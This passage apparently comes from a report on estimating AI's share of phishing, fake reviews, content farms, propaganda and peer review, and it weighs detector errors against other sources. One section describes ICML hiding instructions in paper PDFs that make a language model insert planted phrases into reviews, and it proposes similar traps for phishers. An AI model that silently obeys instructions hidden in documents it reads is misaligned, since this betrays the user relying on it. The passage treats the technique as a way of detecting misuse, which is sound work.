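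The web page for KnowBe4's later edition, *2026 Phishing Threat Trends Report, Vol. 8* (2026), highlights a 29.8% rise in phishing in 2026 and attackers' use of AI platforms to host phishing pages. An email that links to such a page involves AI in some sense, even if a person wrote it. Counting these emails together with AI-written ones would raise the share that involves AI, even if the proportion written by AI stayed the same.

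An update of Hao and colleagues' study would be more useful than another broad percentage. The researchers could run their original detector and a newer one on Barracuda emails from both April 2025 and late 2026. They would first need to test both detectors on text from current models, so that a change in detector accuracy isn't mistaken for a change in AI use. Publishing those test results with the number of emails each detector flagged would let readers see whether the minimum share of AI-written emails had changed and how far the true share might exceed it.

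## Checking figures for other abuse and figures not based on detectors

Researchers and companies have also estimated how much AI text there is in product reviews, on websites and in peer review, but few of them measured their detector's errors on the same kind of text. Other figures don't rely on a detector. The FBI counts fraud victims who mention AI, AI companies report the abusers they catch, and one scientific conference hid instructions in papers to expose reviewers who gave the papers to a language model. These sources have different errors from detectors, so they can help check the detector-based figures.

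### Product reviews

A detector can estimate how many reviews involve AI, but not how many are fraudulent, because an honest customer can also ask a chatbot to write a review.

Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, ran the commercial detector ZeroGPT on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera products. They were studying how readers rate AI-written reviews, so they didn't publish a corrected share. But their data include reviews from before ChatGPT, which makes a rough correction possible with the lower-limit formula used earlier for spam:

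| | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, July 2022 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Flag rate, July 2023 | 2.3% | 6% |
| Minimum AI share, July 2023 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

False positives probably account for about half of the flags on Amazon in 2023 and most of those on Yelp. ZeroGPT's website claims a false-positive rate of 1% to 2%, which fits the Yelp reviews but is too low for the Amazon ones.

Many reviews are too short to score. Knight and colleagues had to drop 23.3% of the Yelp reviews for this reason. If none of those involved AI, the minimum AI share for all Yelp reviews would fall from 0.8% to 0.6%.

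Pangram Labs' *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) used the company's detector on 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products and found 909, about 3%, that were AI-generated "with high confidence". The 2023 flag rate was 6%, but the correction reduces it to about 3% as well, so there is no evidence that AI use has fallen. The two studies also used different detectors and products.

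Spero reports no control period. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, the minimum AI share would be 2% instead of 3%. The front page is also a selective sample. Knight and colleagues found that readers gave flagged reviews fewer "helpful" votes, so Amazon's ranking may push AI-written reviews onto later pages.

Of the reviews that Spero's detector flagged, 93% had a badge showing that the reviewer had bought the product. This could mean that many honest customers use chatbots or that sellers pay people to buy and praise their products, but it's impossible to tell which from the text alone.

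Originality.ai, another detector company, gives a much higher figure for luxury hotel reviews. Its *1 in 5 Luxury Hotel Reviews Are AI-Generated in 2025* (2025) puts AI's share above 20% in major US cities. Hotel guests may use AI more than Amazon customers do, or the detector may mistake polished hotel descriptions for AI text. Running the detector on hotel reviews from 2021 would show how much of the 20% could be false positives.

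Good results on a test set wouldn't answer that question. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach's *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (2026) describes a detector trained on AI-written reviews of businesses that reached an F-measure of 99.98% on similar text but did worse on the RAID benchmark. Human checkers can't replace a control sample either. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) concluded that neither people nor language models could tell AI-written fake product reviews from real ones.

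Platforms also publish the number of reviews they remove. Tripadvisor flagged and removed 214,000 AI-generated reviews in 2024 (Tripadvisor, 2025). According to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*, users submitted 31.1 million reviews that year, so the removals amount to 0.7% of submissions. This share measures enforcement, and it would double if Tripadvisor's filter became twice as sensitive, even if reviewers' behavior stayed the same.

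*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) does not use detectors. It uses 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 to study the week after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. It compares verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones, which are easier to fake. For example, if the share of one-star reviews rose from 20% to 21% among unverified reviews and from 5.0% to 5.2% among verified ones, the estimated effect of the release would be the difference between the two increases, or 0.8 percentage points.

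Lerman and colleagues found that unverified reviews became more negative after new models came out, and suggest that companies were using AI to attack competitors. Price cuts had no such effect. A change in writing style can't distort this method's results, but the method assumes that nothing else affected the two kinds of review differently in those weeks. It also detects only changes around each release, so it would miss a company that had been posting the same number of AI-written reviews every week. For this reason, they do not estimate AI's overall share.

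### Content farms and scam websites

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), the most thorough recent study of AI-written websites, estimates that 20.9% of the sites Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 have mostly machine-written prose. This figure is based on roughly 2,800 sites and appears to cover sites new to the archive, because the study dates each site by its earliest sampled page. Across the whole sample, which starts in 2020, the share is 7.3%.

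He and Govindan scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and trained a simple classifier on the spread of the scores. Judging a site by one page missed 15.2% of AI-dominated sites, while using 15 pages missed 1.5%. But text from a template can cause the same mistake on many pages of a site, so they excluded pages that shared more than half their text with other pages on the site. They also excluded short pages and lists. These filters reduced the false-positive rate for sites from 1.7% to 0.12%. One remaining false positive was a site that hosts the Bible, which is highly predictable to a language model trained on many copies of it.

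With those error rates, the correction raises the estimate only from 20.9% to 21.1%. However, the control sites date from 2014, and the false-positive rate may have risen since. The classifier flagged 2.0% of the sites that first appear in the second half of 2022. Some of those sites may have added AI-written pages later, but even if every flag were a mistake, the 2026 share would still be at least 19%.

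Misses are a much bigger problem. He and Govindan built 67 sites with the website builder Wix in September 2026, and their classifier missed every one. It also missed all their test sites written by GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models. If half of new AI-dominated sites came from models like these, the true share would be about 42%.

These misses could also explain why the measured share of AI-dominated sites fell from 25.0% among sites first archived in early 2025 to 20.9% among those first archived a year later. He and Govindan suspect that newer models caused the dip. Visokay and colleagues, who rely mainly on a different detector, estimate that AI's share of all webpages has grown faster since early 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. The two studies measure different things, but a fall in AI use among new sites would be surprising while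 growth across the web was speeding up.

Replacing Binoculars with Pangram would help, since Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small test, half of them from the new Wix sites. He and Govindan estimate that running Pangram on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

These figures don't measure the share of scam sites that use AI. The AI-dominated sites include those of real plumbers and clinics, while many scam sites are too small to classify. Only about 9% of the sites that He and Govindan sampled had 15 suitable pages, and a fake bank login page has almost no prose. The number of sites also overstates the number of people behind them. One advertising account was linked to 18 sites with more than 290,000 posts in total.

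NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, looks specifically for content farms, which are sites that mass-produce articles. It uses Pangram to find sites with substantial AI text, and its analysts then remove false positives. In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues counted 3,006 AI content farms in March 2026. The count had more than doubled in a year, but an automated search system may have made content farms easier to find. The count also doesn't show what fraction of news sites, or of content farms, use AI.

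The security company Netcraft has identified AI-written scam sites by looking for clear traces of a chatbot, such as a product description that mentions the model's "last knowledge update". Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale* describes a rise from 165 such sites a day to 450 during July 2024. A person is unlikely to write such a phrase by accident, so this method should produce few false positives. But it misses scammers who delete the chatbot's remarks, and their number could change over time.

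A few gangs can also cause much of the trend. Netcraft attributes 30% of July's increase to one operator of fake shops. It also found a fake investment site whose owner had apparently used a language model to reword another site's AI-written text. Such copying can remove the obvious traces of AI, or spread them to sites whose owners have never used a chatbot.

Netcraft later counted 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands (McCarty Carino, 2026, *AI makes it easier to code websites, including ones that scam consumers*). Dividing this by the 1,069,681 phishing attacks that APWG counted in the second quarter of 2026 would not give a meaningful percentage, because the counts cover different periods and use different rules for what counts as one site. Netcraft may also count a website as AI-generated if AI wrote its code, regardless of who wrote the text.

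### Influence operations

The public evidence on influence operations, in which governments or political groups secretly spread propaganda, consists mostly of individual cases. For example, NewsGuard's *Reports* describe 34 TikTok accounts that posted AI content attacking the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar before the April 2026 election. This shows that a campaign used AI, but not what share of campaigns use it. The posts were also videos, which a text detector can't score.

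He and Govindan cite research that found AI's share of fact-checked disinformation was growing. That share covers only the claims fact-checkers chose to examine, which are probably more prominent than the average propaganda post. If AI helped posts spread, fact-checkers would be more likely to see them, and their collection would overstate AI's share.

Translation is a further problem for detectors because an operation may write one message and have a model translate it into ten languages. Pangram's open model has low sensitivity outside English, so it might flag only about a third of the posts in a non-English campaign written entirely by AI. An analyst who corrected that figure using the detector's English sensitivity would conclude that people wrote half the campaign. Many social media posts are also shorter than the detector's 50-word minimum.

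A better approach would be to start with campaigns that investigators have already identified and estimate AI's share separately for each language. If a campaign began before 2022, its posts from before that year would provide the control sample.

### Hidden instructions in peer review

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two sets of rules for the researchers who reviewed papers for its 2026 meeting. ICML's *LLM Policy* let some reviewers give a paper to a privacy-compliant language model, while others had agreed to use no language model at all. The same AI-assisted review could therefore be allowed or forbidden depending on the reviewer, and text detection could not show which.

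*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught reviewers who broke the stricter rule. They put an instruction in each paper's PDF that a person wouldn't normally see, which told a language model to include two particular phrases in the review. They found 795 reviews by 506 people that broke the rule, and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of those reviewers.

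The risk of false accusations is low because of how they chose the phrases. They drew two at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, which allows more than 14 billion pairs. Suppose a human-written review happened to contain five phrases from the list. Those five make ten pairs, so the chance that one of them is the paper's own pair is less than one in a billion. Even if every one of the roughly 80,000 reviews ICML received contained five phrases from the list, the chance of any false match would be about 0.00006.

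Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, under the stricter policy, the chance they had wrongly flagged even one review (the family-wise error rate) was 0.0001. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low false-positive rate for each review, because a detector with a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 800 of 80,000 human-written reviews.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on old text, because the random draw makes a chance match unlikely however people write. The main remaining risk was that a reviewer might notice the hidden instruction and quote it as a warning, so someone read every flagged review to rule this out.

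The method misses many violations. In tests, most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instruction, edit out the phrases, or ask a model to polish a review without giving it the paper. The technique was public knowledge for almost all of the review period, so the 795 reviews probably came from the most careless users.

The published rate of about 1% divides the 795 violations by all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use a model. If half of the reviews came under the stricter policy, the rate among them would be about 2%.

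AI Productivity reports a separate analysis that put AI's share of reviews at 21% for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. This doesn't contradict ICML's 1%, because the ICML figure excludes everyone who had permission to use a model and counts only violations the organisers could prove.

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes a critic who calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" because they leave the larger problems of peer review unsolved. The critic objects to the policy, so the count could still be accurate.

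Planted signals could also help in studies of phishing. A company could create a web page for an imaginary employee and hide a similar instruction in it. If a phishing email to that employee contained the chosen phrases, a model had almost certainly read the page. This method would catch only attackers who automate their research on targets, so it couldn't measure AI's share of ordinary spam.

### What fraud victims report

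The earlier figures for AI's share, 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses ($893 million), come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

These percentages show how often victims mention AI. According to PPC Land, the FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentioned AI, and acknowledges that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Victims may later work out that a voice was cloned, but a well-written email gives them little reason to suspect a language model.

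False positives are possible too. A scammer might sell shares in an imaginary AI trading program without using AI, and the victim's complaint would still mention AI.

An analyst can treat the victim as a detector. The sensitivity is the chance that the victim of an AI-assisted scam mentions AI, and the false-positive rate is the chance that any other victim does. The simple correction then gives very different shares, depending on what the analyst assumes:

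| Victims of AI-assisted scams who mention AI | Other victims who mention AI | AI's share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 38% |

Nobody has measured these rates, so the FBI's figures are compatible with anything from a very small share to a large one. Investigators could estimate the first rate from scams where seized computers prove that the gang used a language model. They would need to find the complaints from victims of those scams and count how many mention AI.

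The 2025 report was the first to give separate figures for AI, so there is no earlier year to compare it with. Later increases could be misleading, because victims will mention AI more often as they hear more about it.

Reporting systems can also distort trends. APWG's count of phishing campaigns fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. APWG warns that email services sometimes block people from forwarding phishing emails to it, which can lower the count even when phishing hasn't declined.

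AI's share of losses is higher than its share of complaints mainly because of investment fraud. According to PPC Land, investment fraud accounted for $632 million of AI-related losses, about 71% of the total. Without it, AI's share of losses would be 2.1%, close to its share of complaints. A few hundred large investment losses could therefore noticeably change the headline figure.

### Threat reports and incident databases

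OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies publish reports on people they have caught using their models for scams, hacking or propaganda. These reports contain some of the strongest evidence of AI use, because the company can see what the user asked for and what the model wrote. But each company sees only how its own models are used, and nobody can monitor an open-weight model that a scammer runs on a private computer.

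The reports also lack a useful denominator. Suppose a company bans 50 scam gangs one year and 100 the next. AI use among scammers may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators or gained customers from a rival. Dividing the 100 gangs by the company's number of users would give the share of users it caught running scams, not the share of scams that use AI.

Threat reports could be more useful for measuring sensitivity. An AI company could run a detector on text its model produced for confirmed scammers and publish the percentage flagged. It could also count how many of these scammers asked for complete emails and how many asked only for corrections or translations, which test sets can't show. The scammers the company catches may be less careful than those it misses, so the measured sensitivity would probably be somewhat too high.

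Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, often from the news. They are useful for finding new kinds of abuse, but journalists are more likely to cover an unusual deepfake than an ordinary phishing email. The number of entries can also rise because editors become more interested in AI.

Entries also vary in how much they cover. The OECD entry on AI-written spam mentioned earlier is based on a study of hundreds of thousands of emails, while another entry might describe one phone call. A percentage calculated from such entries would have no clear meaning.

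### Using one source to check another

Two sources are most useful together when they cover the same texts but have different errors. For example, ICML could run a detector on its reviews and use those with hidden phrases to measure the detector's sensitivity.

Suppose there were 20,000 reviews under the stricter policy. A detector flags 1,200 of them, or 6%, including 90% of the 795 confirmed violations. It also flags 0.5% of reviews from before ChatGPT. The simple correction gives

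(0.06 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) = 6.1%

or about 1,230 AI-written reviews. The hidden phrases would have caught roughly 65% of them. The real total would probably be higher, because reviewers who edit a model's text are likely to escape both methods.

If the sources cover different things, the analyst should first write down the unit, population and definition for each.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses | Main source of false positives |
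|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | Texts that look AI-written | Edited text and new models | Human text in a similar style |
| Leftover chatbot remarks | Texts with obvious traces | Scammers who delete them | Copied text |
| Hidden instructions | Reviews with planted phrases | Edited reviews and models that ignore the instruction | Reviewers who quote the instruction |
| Victims' complaints | Victims who mention AI | Victims who don't notice it | Scams that only advertise AI |
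| Threat reports | Abusers a company catches | Other companies' models and open-weight models | Legitimate users mistaken for abusers |
| Incident databases | Publicised cases | Cases nobody reports | Mistaken news reports |

### Why 51% of spam and 4% of losses can both be right

The estimate of at least 51% for spam and the FBI's 4.3% differ in all three respects. The spam estimate is a share of the spam emails that Barracuda detected, and it comes from running an AI detector on their text. The FBI's figure is a share of money, covers every kind of internet crime that people reported to the FBI, and relies on what victims noticed.

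The difference between messages and money matters most. Most spam never costs anyone anything, while a single investment scam can take a victim's life savings. The FBI's figures for 2025 show how uneven the losses are:

| Type of crime | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| Business email compromise | 2.5% | 14.6% |
| Investment fraud | 7.2% | 41.4% |

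Cryptocurrency scams caused most of the investment losses. According to the FBI, they typically begin with text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps, so a study of spam email would miss most of them.

A rough calculation shows that the two figures are compatible. Suppose AI wrote the messages behind 51% of phishing losses and 14% of losses from business email compromise, as in the email study, and had no part in any other crime. (Phishing isn't the same as spam, so this is only an illustration.) AI's share of all losses would be

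0.51 × 1.0% + 0.14 × 14.6% = 2.6%

AI could therefore write half of all phishing and still be involved in less than 4% of losses.

The 2.6% doesn't confirm the FBI's 4.3%, because the two percentages may cover largely different crimes. Few victims of an AI-written invoice scam would know to mention AI, so most of the 2.6% could be missing from the FBI's figure. If the two groups didn't overlap at all, and every complaint that mentioned AI was correct, AI's share of losses would be 6.9%. It would be higher if AI also helped with investment scams whose victims never noticed its use.
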